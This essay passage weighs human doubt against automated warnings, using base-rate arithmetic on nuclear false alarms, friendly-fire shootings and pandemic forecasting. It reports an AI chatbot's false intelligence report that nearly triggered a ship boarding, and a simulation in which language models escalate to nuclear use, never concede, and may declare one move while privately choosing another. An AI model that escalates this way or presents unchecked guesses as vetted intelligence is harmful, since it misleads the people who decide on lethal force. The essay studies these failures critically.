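The hit rate is uncertain too, but it matters much less. If the system detected only half of all attacks, the chance that the alarm was real would fall from 1% to 0.5%.

The 81 years without nuclear use in war are consistent with a yearly risk of up to about 3.7% (section 6). If a 3.7% risk were spread evenly over the hours of a year, the alarm would be about 4% likely to be real, still far below 50%. So in ordinary times, the case against launching on a single alarm doesn't require an exact base rate.

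In a crisis, the chance of an attack in a particular hour could be far above the long-run average, and history is little help in estimating how far. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the alarm alone would raise it to about 50%. The officer's doubt would then matter much more, because it would lower the chance to about 5%. But the 5% figure assumes a likelihood ratio of 1/20, which nobody can measure without real attacks.

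## Nuclear alerts: when a person vetoes an alarm

The officer's doubt in the worked alarm was worth 20 to 1 only because the example needed a number. Real officers have doubted real alarms, and their reasons give some idea of what such a doubt is worth. These four alarms are among the best documented:

| | What the system showed | Who doubted it, and why | Time to resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | A full-scale Soviet missile attack | Staff at several command posts, because satellites and radars reported nothing | About 6 minutes |
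| United States, 3 June 1980 | Missile launches, in numbers that kept changing | Staff at two headquarters, because the sensors reported nothing and the screens disagreed | Minutes |
| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | One American missile, then four more | Stanislav Petrov, for several reasons | About 5 minutes to decide, roughly 20 to be sure |
| Russia, 25 January 1995 | One missile rising from the direction of the Norwegian Sea | Officers tracking its path, which led away from Russia | About 10 minutes |

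In 1979, test data got into the live computers of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. The data showed an attack that looked convincing because someone had designed it to. Fighter jets took off, as did the emergency command plane for the president, who was not on board.

NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages to other command posts, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began changing some of the zeros to twos, so the messages falsely reported missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but when their headquarters phoned NORAD, staff there had no sign of a launch. The fault came back three days later, and engineers then traced it.

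The Russian alarm of 1995 came from a Norwegian research rocket sent to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crew. Officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, reportedly for the first time in an emergency. The incident is the usual example of a false warning that led a national leader to consider a nuclear launch, although some analysts doubt that Russia came close.

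The Americans didn't need a hunch in either case. The faults were in the computers between the sensors and the screens, so staff could check the sensors directly. In 1983 the fault was in what the satellites detected. Only a different kind of sensor could have exposed it, and Petrov had to decide before that could happen.

### Petrov's five minutes

Petrov was the lieutenant colonel in charge of the night shift at a bunker south of Moscow that monitored satellites watching American missile fields. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were very tense. Shortly after midnight, Petrov's screen showed a launch warning with its reliability rated "highest". Warnings of four more launches followed. After about five minutes, he told his superiors that the alarm was false.

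In 1999 Petrov told David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". He also gave reasons, but he already knew he had been right, so they may have been tidier than his thinking at the time.

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He had learned in training that an American attack would be massive, and the strength of his reason depends entirely on how accurate that prediction was. Suppose 60% of satellite faults would show five missiles or fewer. If only 2% of real attacks would begin that small, the likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.6, or 1 to 30, which is strong evidence of a false alarm. But Soviet leaders also feared a small strike meant to kill them before they could respond. If 30% of real attacks would begin that small, the ratio is only 1 to 2. Petrov had no way to know whether 2% or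 30% was closer to the truth.

He had better grounds for distrusting the satellites. The system had entered service only the year before, and Petrov, an engineer who knew it well, thought it had been rushed. This part of his judgment came closest to trained recognition, because he had watched the equipment work and fail on ordinary days. Even so, he didn't recognise this particular fault and knew only that the system was prone to mistakes. The satellites viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle, so that the flame of a rising missile would stand out against black space. That night the sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up so that sunlight glinted off high clouds, and the computer registered the glints as launches.

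The ground radars also reported nothing, which sounds decisive but wasn't yet. Radar can't see over the horizon, so for the first several minutes it would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were coming:

chance of silence in an attack / chance of silence without one ≈ 1 / 1

Once any missiles should have been in view, radar silence became evidence against an attack. If the radars would have detected 95% of attacks by then, silence has a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 20, which would cut an even chance of attack to about 5%. Petrov decided before most of that evidence could arrive. He did have one other source of evidence. By his account, the staff watching the satellites' images had seen no missiles, though conditions made it hard to see anything.

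The outcome also depended on luck. Another officer could easily have been on duty, and Petrov thought that colleagues with a purely military education might simply have reported the attack. The clouds might also have produced 50 glints instead of five, which would have removed his best-known reason for doubting the alarm. He later estimated the odds that he was right at 50/50.

If Petrov really thought the odds of an attack were even, "I can't tell" would have been a more accurate report than "false alarm". An even chance of attack is far too low to justify a launch but more than enough to justify waking a general. One defence of his report is that he may not have trusted his superiors to react calmly to "I can't tell".

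### What stood behind him

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in the history of Russia's nuclear forces, has cautioned against the claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a war. Petrov had no power to launch anything. His bunker supplied one stream of evidence, and more senior officers would have assessed it and looked for confirmation from other sources. Russia's mission to the United Nations made a similar point in 2006, although it had an interest in making the system sound safe. Bruce Blair, the command expert from section 1, was less reassured, because he thought the people running the Soviet system in 1983 expected an attack and were ready to respond very quickly.

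Some made-up numbers show what is at stake between them. Suppose that, if Petrov had passed the alarm on, the staff above him would have caught the mistake 95% of the time, and that the leader would have refused to launch in 90% of the remaining cases. The chance of war would then have been:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

If the staff had a 50% chance of catching the false alarm and the leader had a 50% chance of refusing to launch, the chance of a launch would have been 25%. Podvig's caution is a reason to prefer an estimate nearer 0.5%, but even that is a large risk for one officer to remove in five minutes.

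Petrov's success is poor evidence that officers in general can tell real alarms from false ones. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have made the same decision. We remember Petrov but not the many other people who correctly dismissed alarms in those years, mostly after routine checks. We also never hear about officers who would have passed his alarm on but weren't working that night. If an officer had wrongly dismissed a real attack, there might be no survivors to report the mistake.

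### When people were the weak point

Famous vetoes should be compared with cases where people misread good data. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the plane climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, but crew members told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

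The crew were in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time and had been warned to expect hostile aircraft. About seven minutes passed between the plane's take-off and the missile launch. The Navy's investigation blamed stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data", in which people fit new information to what they already believe. According to one later explanation, the equipment was also partly to blame. Aegis had changed the number it used to identify the airliner and given the old number to another aircraft, so someone who asked about the old number could have got an accurate answer about the wrong plane.

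By the definition in section 1, the crew didn't override the system, because they didn't know they were contradicting it. But the captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had judged the same aircraft harmless. An officer on the *Vincennes* also called out that it might be a commercial flight, though neither judgment stopped the launch.

In the Patriot shootings of 2003, by contrast, the machine was wrong and people accepted its classification too readily. During the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile designed to attack radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. Between the two shootings, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery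 because its radar seemed to be targeting him.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that the batteries were operating largely automatically and that the Army had trained their crews to trust the software. It also set out the base rate. Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles at targets the Patriots defended, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report:

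41,000 / 10,000 ≈ 4 false missiles

If nine real missiles also appeared on the screen, nearly a third of the missiles shown would be misidentified friendly aircraft. A crew trained to trust the screen would have no reason to suspect this, because the software would still identify 99.99% of the aircraft correctly.

The comparison with 1979 weakens the case for relying on human instinct. The Patriot crews and the NORAD staff faced false threats that looked real. NORAD's staff had about six minutes, another set of instruments, and procedures that required them to check, whereas the Patriot crews had a minute and no second source they could use in time. A braver or wiser officer can't adequately replace the chance to check when a faster weapon or a hidden fault takes it away.

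### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN published Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), which revealed the false report described in section 1. The report had circulated that spring and claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command used AI twice. The analyst first asked a chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI rewrite this answer in the usual layout of an intelligence report. That second step may have done as much damage as the first, because the familiar format made a chatbot's guess look like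 ordinary intelligence work, and commanders can't override an AI judgment if they don't know that AI made it.

Armed personnel were preparing to board, and planes were already in the air. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN as reporting that officials looked deeper "only just before the planned operation". They found the chatbot's mistake, and the military called off the operation.

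The published accounts leave out most of what matters for judging the override. They don't identify the officials or explain why they rechecked the report. Someone may have felt that the report was odd, or a routine review before the mission may have caught the error. The first would be a success for intuition and the second for procedure. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but in CNN's own account, an analyst wrote the report and officials found the error. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and couldn't establish what the ship was actually carrying, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions.

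We also don't know how many such errors get through. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026), CNN's sources said that comparable mistakes had happened before and that the armed forces had no common guidelines for catching AI errors when identifying targets. As with Petrov, we are more likely to hear about a mistake that someone catches than one that nobody notices. Three Democratic senators have since asked that inspectors general get unrestricted access to examine this case and a strike on the Iranian town of Minab. But IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish either failure.

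The ship incident was not a nuclear alert, but boarding the ship could have contributed to one. A clash with China would have raised the base rate of attack for every warning system on both sides, so an ambiguous signal the next morning would have looked far more like an attack.

### Language models in simulated crises

AI systems might also give advice on what to do in such a crisis. In February 2026 the strategist Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the results of an experiment in which language models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model did the following:

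1. It assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do.
4. It privately chose what it would actually do, which could be different.

Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act, and only the player whose move had changed knew it was an accident.

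| | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it reached at least the threat of a strategic nuclear strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. Both of its all-out wars came from simulated accidents, though it had chosen an extreme action before each accident. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

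Eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. No model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. Payne suggests that training may have made the models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. When the games had a deadline, it used them every time and won most matches. If real systems behave similarly, a model that seems restrained in tests without a deadline could give very different advice to a president who has less than ten minutes to decide.

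The models also sometimes described a danger and then failed to act on it. Gemini wrote that an opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat, and the opponent struck. Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn. So a system whose advice includes a sensible warning about its own limits hasn't necessarily corrected for them.

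The experiment has serious limits as evidence about real alerts. The models were choosing a strategy, while an officer like Petrov has to decide whether an attack is happening, and nobody in the game had sensors to check. The simulation presented each crisis as a contest that one side would win, which probably encouraged aggression, and the models may have treated nuclear war as a move in a game. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario, because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario. The experiment included only 21 games, and AI companies have released newer models since.

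There were no human players either, so the results can't show whether people would have done better. Payne cites earlier research by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that compared the two in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts. But that was also a game with imaginary consequences. The safest conclusion from all these results is that we shouldn't assume an AI adviser will be cautious by default.

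### The argument over AI in nuclear command

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That position has the broadest official support. It rules out the most direct danger, a machine launching nuclear weapons by itself, and states can agree to it without revealing how their systems work. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* treats the agreement as only a starting point. American policy is broader on paper, since the United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" matters most for false alarms because it covers the systems used to warn the president that an attack is under way.

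AI is already moving into that part of the process. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that AI enhances China's systems for command, surveillance and reconnaissance. Supporters of such uses can point to the false alarms themselves. In 1980 the number of missiles jumped about without any logic. In 1983 anyone could have calculated the angle of the sun, and in 1995 Norway's notice was sitting in an office. A program that checked all of this within seconds might have ended each alarm before it reached a senior officer. After 1983, Soviet engineers turned part of Petrov's doubt into a rule, in the sense of section 4, by comparing their satellites' warnings with those of a satellite in a different orbit.

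A filter like this has a cost that is easy to miss. Take the warning system from the previous section, which raises slightly less than one false alarm a year and whose alarms are about 1% likely to be real. Suppose an AI filter, whose errors are independent of the system's, rejects 99% of its false alarms but also wrongly rejects 5% of real attacks. For the alarms that get through:

odds of an attack = (1 / 101) × (0.95 / 0.01) ≈ 0.94

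The chance that such an alarm is real is about 48%, and officers would see a false one only about once a century. That is a great improvement in most ways. But an officer's doubt is most useful when the officer can match the alarm to a familiar fault (section 2), and these officers would have no familiar faults. The one false alarm that reached them would be unusual, and they would have good reason to believe it. Nor can anyone measure the 5% without real attacks to test the filter on. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, accepts that AI may help with tasks such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, but warns that some risks are inherent in machine learning.

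In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that stealthy and hypersonic missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct a response that leaders had chosen in advance. Their concern is failing to respond to a real attack, which a human veto can't prevent. An enemy has more reason to attack if it believes it can destroy the American leadership before anyone gives an order.

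The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, or Perimeter, still relied on a person to launch. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and, if it couldn't reach the leadership, passed authority to launch to a lower-level official. It may even have made leaders more patient. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that a leader who was unsure about a warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, because retaliation no longer depended on the leader surviving. This is the best argument for automated retaliation, since it would relieve the pressure that makes false alarms so dangerous. But it works only if the system waits for actual nuclear explosions, and the proposal to respond faster than a human can conflicts with waiting.

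Schwartz and Horowitz are worried about systems that would launch nuclear weapons automatically, and don't recommend them. They presented British members of parliament and members of the public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they come to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when an automated system would carry it out. A government might therefore automate its weapons to threaten other countries as well as to deter an attack.

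The threat is more credible for the same reason that it is more dangerous. An ordinary nuclear threat is hard to believe, because the leader who made it might refuse to carry it out when the time came. Automation removes the person who might refuse, and with them anyone in Petrov's position. If such a system had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 50 years would be:

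1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Defenders could reply that the risk of a deliberate attack without the system might be higher. Section 6 explains why the record cannot settle that.

A person can keep the final decision and still have little control over it. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin make this case in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argue that present AI systems could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying people's mental blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. All of this could happen without breaking the promise that Biden and Xi made. Slovic goes furthest in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* (2026), where he concludes that states should reduce the risks now but ultimately eliminate the weapons.

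Leaders had blind spots and too much information long before AI. A good system could help by picking out what matters, but it would also make the president more dependent on its selection. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into practical safeguards. Staff could end the alarms of 1979 and 1980 quickly because they could check the satellite and radar data directly, which suggests that one safeguard should be to keep each sensor's readings available to staff within a few minutes. If an AI system combined all the readings into a single assessment and staff could no longer check them separately in that time, the person with the authority to veto an alarm would have nothing to check it against.

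## Pandemics: when a person acts before the models do

During an outbreak, an official who disagrees with a system more often wants to start something it hasn't recommended, such as testing travellers or ordering vaccine, whereas an officer who doubts a missile alarm usually wants to stop something. Early steps against a pandemic work best before the evidence is good enough to convince everyone, and if no pandemic is coming, they often waste only money and effort.

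The reason is exponential growth:

cases after a delay = cases now × 2^(delay / doubling time)

Suppose a city has 40 cases, each with 20 contacts to trace, and enough staff to trace 2,000 people. The staff can therefore handle 100 cases. If the health minister waits two weeks for better data:

| Cases double every | Cases after two weeks | Contacts to trace | Staff reach their limit after |
|---|---|---|---|
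| 3 days | 1,016 | about 20,300 | 4 days |
| 5 days | 279 | about 5,600 | 7 days |
| 10 days | 106 | about 2,100 | 13 days |

The minister will have much better evidence by then, but the staff can no longer trace everyone in even the slowest of these outbreaks.

Delay causes fewer deaths than this formula implies if people change their behaviour before the government acts. The UK's public inquiry into COVID-19 reported in November 2025 that locking down a week before 23 March 2020 would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, or roughly half. With a doubling time of three days, the formula implies that acting a week earlier would have prevented about 80%. The inquiry's figure comes from modelling, according to Dawn's *UK Covid probe faults ‘lack of urgency’ for ‘thousands of deaths’* (2025). The inquiry also thought that voluntary steps before 16 March might have made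 a lockdown unnecessary, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. Delay can therefore leave a government with only drastic options.

### The swine flu that didn't spread

In February 1976, a laboratory identified a new influenza virus in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the 1918 virus, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Blood tests showed that it had infected more than 200 recruits, but investigators found no cases in the surrounding communities.

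*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insider's account of what followed. David Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC) at the time and lost his job afterwards, so he had a reason to defend the decision. In a March memo, he recommended enough vaccine for the whole population, arguing that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford agreed. The programme had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn.

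The pandemic never came, but some of the people who received the vaccine developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* puts the excess at about ten cases per million vaccinations:

45 million × 10 per million = 450 cases

Between 3% and 10% of people with the syndrome die, which implies roughly 14 to 45 deaths. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December.

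The experts were right that the virus was new and could pass between people, but they didn't know how often a virus that spreads through a barracks goes on to spread through a country. Many of them also believed that a pandemic was due at any time, which made the Fort Dix cases look more ominous.

The quiet summer that followed gave them little evidence about whether a pandemic was coming. In 1918, influenza had broken out at an army camp in April but hadn't spread widely until late summer, so a few quiet months were likely either way. By December, the continued quiet was much stronger evidence against a pandemic.

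The officials also treated making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision, though they could have decided each separately. Making it was urgent, because manufacturers grew it in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. Injecting it was less urgent, and one member of the advisory committee wanted to stockpile it instead. Others feared that the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. Even at 4.5 million people a week, a programme that started after the virus had spread would indeed have reached many people too late. But a stockpile would have preserved most of the benefit of acting early without exposing 45 million healthy people to the risk of a rare side effect.

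### Who warned about COVID-19, and when

The early warnings about COVID-19 came from both people and machines:

| Date | Who | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan | Told former classmates that seven patients had an illness like SARS | Police reprimanded him on 3 January |
| 30 December | HealthMap, an automated monitor | Flagged a news report of unexplained pneumonia | Its own staff took days to see how important it was |
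| 30 December | Marjorie Pollack, an editor at ProMED, an outbreak-reporting service | Published a request for information about the cases | Specialists around the world read it |
| 31 December | BlueDot, a Canadian company with an automated monitor | Alerted its clients | Few governments acted strongly for weeks |
| 25 February 2020 | Helen Chu, a flu researcher in Seattle | Began testing stored flu samples for the virus without official approval | She found a case with no travel history; officials later told her team to stop |

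*Artificial intelligence for coordinating vaccine design, antiviral discovery, and real-world monitoring* credits BlueDot with a week's lead over official alerts. BlueDot had that lead over the later international alerts, but Wuhan's health commission published a notice on 31 December.

Comparing HealthMap with Pollack is more useful. The Associated Press reported in February 2020 that HealthMap had rated the seriousness of its alert at only three out of five. Pollack had started working on her alert hours earlier, after a contact emailed her about a post on a Chinese forum. ProMED's notice compared the online chatter to the rumours before the 2003 SARS outbreak. That fits Kahneman and Klein's account of intuition as recognition, although one earlier case provides very little practice.

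Not every skilled forecaster was alarmed. On 20 February, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave only a 3% chance that WHO would have counted more than 200,000 cases by 20 March. By that date, WHO had counted about 234,000. One miss doesn't prove they were badly calibrated, but an official who consulted the best available forecasters would have felt reassured.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, there was often no model to override. McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed specialists in disease modelling from February 2020, when few computational models had published forecasts, for *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*. WHO had declared an international emergency on 30 January, so governments that hesitated in February were discounting an official warning as well as intuition and computer models. The UK inquiry called that February a "lost month", according to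 Outlook India's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*.

A fair test of such warnings would also count the ones about outbreaks that fizzled out.

### Guessing the toll

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, did count the wrong answers. In April 2020 they asked 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, modellers and clinicians, and 2,086 members of the public to forecast the rest of the year. These are the median answers:

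| | Experts | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths in 2020 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections in 2020 | 4 million | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | about 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | about 4.6 |

The public thought the disease was much rarer and much deadlier than it was. The experts did better on every question but still expected fewer than half of the deaths. Everyone also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The experts' ranges contained it 36% to 57% of the time, depending on the question, and the public's 8% to 20%.

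An earlier German survey that Recchia and colleagues cite shows how badly intuition can handle exponential growth. In mid-March 2020, participants forecast the number of German deaths by the end of the year. The death toll passed their median forecast 16 days later.

But people sometimes guess too high. Only 37% of the published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak came within 50% of the actual number of deaths, and four of the seven best-case forecasts were still too high.

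### People against models

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, compared people's forecasts with models' forecasts every week from October 2020 to March 2021. The table shows each method's average error when forecasting two weeks ahead, relative to a combination of other teams' models.

| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
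| Combined human forecasts | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Combined models | 1 | 1 |
| A model that extends the current growth rate | 1.40 | 1.79 |

People predicted cases better than models did, but models predicted deaths better. Bosse and colleagues suggest that people had information that was hard to build into a model. When German cases peaked in November, neither people nor models predicted the turn, but people adjusted to it fastest, possibly because they knew about a broken-leg cue: the government had just announced a partial lockdown. Deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, so a model can calculate them more reliably than a person can.

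The human forecasters were also far too confident. Their 90% ranges contained the actual number of cases only 55% of the time two weeks ahead, and 38% four weeks ahead. The study was small, with a median of six people forecasting each number. But in a later British comparison, people also did better on cases and worse on deaths, according to *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025).

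These comparisons took place in the middle of a pandemic, when everyone had months of data. Bosse and colleagues describe earlier research that is closer to the problem of a new disease. People beat models at forecasting two American flu seasons, but did slightly worse than models on the chikungunya virus when it arrived in the Americas, where it had been almost unknown. If that result is typical, human intuition about the course of an epidemic loses its advantage when the disease is unfamiliar.

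### AI forecasts and AI monitors

AI now forecasts familiar diseases well. Influpaint, which uses the same kind of AI as image generators, competes in the CDC's weekly flu-forecasting challenge. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that its average error ranked 24th of 27 models in 2023–24 and first of 36 in 2024–25, although it came 11th on a relative measure. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes programs, written by Google's AI, that forecast American COVID-19 hospital admissions. Their average error score over the 2024–25 season was 26, compared with 29 for the official combination of models.

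Google's system chose its program for each period by testing candidates on the previous six weeks of data. A new disease starts without that data, and an outbreak that doubles every three days would grow 16,000-fold in the six weeks needed to collect it. *Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness* (2026) finds no prospective evidence yet that AI models improve decisions during an outbreak of Ebola or a related virus.

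Detecting an outbreak is a different task, and AI monitors have made progress on it. *Predicting pandemics, predicting people* (2026) describes a system that caught 83% of outbreaks, a median of 9.3 days before official confirmation, and 77% of its alarms were correct. The paper also warns against expecting the same results elsewhere. A pandemic alarm based on equally strong evidence would be far less reliable, because pandemics are much rarer than outbreaks.

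WHO's monitoring system scans news, social media and some local radio, and 44 of the 47 countries in its African region use it. In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), WHO's Etien Luc Koua credits such work with cutting detection time from seven days to two. But the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo went unrecognised for far longer. allAfrica's *Congo-Brazzaville* (2026), a Deutsche Welle report, traces what happened:

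- February: the outbreak probably began, judging by later genetic analysis.
- 30 March: by this date, a series of deaths had frightened people around the town of Mongbwalu, according to a later Red Cross report.
- 5 May: WHO learned of an unknown illness that was killing many of its victims.
- 15 May: laboratory tests identified the Bundibugyo virus, and the government declared an outbreak.

Ebengo, Akilimali and colleagues (2026), in *Early epidemiological and spatial assessment of the Bundibugyo virus outbreak 2026*, estimate an early doubling time of about ten days. If that rate held, cases grew about 24-fold in the 46 days from 30 March to 15 May. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December.

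Zabré (2026), in *Signal integration challenges in African epidemic intelligence*, argues that monitors picked up many of the signs, but nobody combined them quickly enough. Reports of illness, deaths among health workers and movement across the Ugandan border arrived through separate systems. Zabré works for Africa's public health agency and is proposing a system to combine such signals, so he has an interest in this diagnosis. The diagnosis also covers only the ten days after 5 May. The delay of more than a month before that looks more like a failure to report or recognise the deaths at all.

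Nobody has confirmed that the deaths in March were from Ebola. If they were, the residents noticed the danger before doctors or software detected it. They had no medical expertise, but like the Belgian parents in section 2, they knew what was normal. Doctors had attributed several early infections to malaria and typhus, which are far more common there. That is a sensible guess for a single patient, but it can hide a pattern across many. The first laboratory tests were then for the more familiar Zaire type of Ebola. An AI system trained on those diagnoses and test results would have learned the same mistakes.

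### When nothing happens

After a successful response, people see few cases and may conclude that the danger was small. Suppose an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming a pandemic if nobody acts, and that early action would prevent 80% of such pandemics. A minister acts, and no pandemic follows. The chance that there would otherwise have been one is then:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8%

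The minister's supporters will say the action prevented a pandemic, and critics will say it was unnecessary. The absence of a pandemic is little evidence either way. If the minister had done nothing and no pandemic had followed, everyone would know that the outbreak had been harmless. So officials who tend to act get much less informative feedback than officials who tend to wait, and years of experience won't necessarily improve their intuition about when to act.

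Sometimes a neighbouring country provides a comparison. Uganda confirmed its first case on the same day as the Congo and had recorded only 20 cases by 8 July 2026. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* reports that Uganda detected the outbreak in six days and completed its early response in two. Without the Congo's outbreak for comparison, Uganda's 20 cases might have looked like a minor scare. The comparison is imperfect because 15 of the 20 patients caught the virus elsewhere and Uganda didn't face the same insecurity as the eastern Congo.

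The swine flu of 1976 is less ambiguous than most cases. The vaccine can't have prevented a pandemic, because the virus had already failed to spread for months before anyone was vaccinated. Sencer and Millar don't claim that it did. They defend the decision based on what officials knew at the time, and argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. Judging the decision by what officials knew is right, but it doesn't settle whether it was wise to give people the vaccine when officials could have stored it.

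### What a hunch can justify

No one may ever know whether the person or the model was right, so an early override needs a justification that holds even if the hunch is wrong. Whether it has one depends mostly on how much harm and expense the action would cause.

An AI-based monitor called EPIWATCH found 310 outbreaks of unknown cause in 2020–2022, according to Honeyman, Gurdasani and colleagues (2025), in *Global Epidemiology of Outbreaks of Unknown Cause Identified by Open-Source Intelligence, 2020–2022*. That is about 100 a year. If one of them starts a pandemic every 30 years, the chance for any particular one is about 1 in 3,000, or 0.03%. Now suppose an experienced doctor has a bad feeling about one of them, and that the feeling is as informative as the Belgian doctors' (a likelihood ratio of about 25):

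odds of a pandemic = (1 / 2,999) × 25 ≈ 1 / 120

That is a chance of about 0.8%. With made-up costs, the threshold rule from section 7 gives:

| Action | Loss if there is no pandemic | Loss prevented if there is one | Act if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send investigators and test patients | $1 million | $10 billion | 0.01% |
| Reserve vaccine production | $50 million | $10 billion | 0.5% |
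| Close schools for a month | $20 billion | $200 billion | 9% |

Investigators should go to every outbreak of unknown cause, even if nobody has a hunch and the models rate it as minor. The doctor's feeling is enough to justify reserving vaccine production, but far from enough to justify closing schools. If only one such outbreak in 30,000 started a pandemic, the feeling would justify only sending investigators.

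Testing also produces evidence. A lockdown that works prevents the cases that would have shown it was needed, but a test shows whether the virus is there. Officials could check Chu's positive result in Seattle, whatever they thought of her judgment. If investigators test 500 patients and find nothing, then by the rule of three from section 6, probably fewer than 0.6% of similar patients are infected. Test results can therefore help officials decide whether one person's hunch justifies a more expensive step.

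Governments still don't have to wait for certainty before taking expensive steps. By mid-March 2020, the case for restrictions in Britain rested on rising infections and what had already happened in Italy, so ministers could justify them without relying on a hunch.

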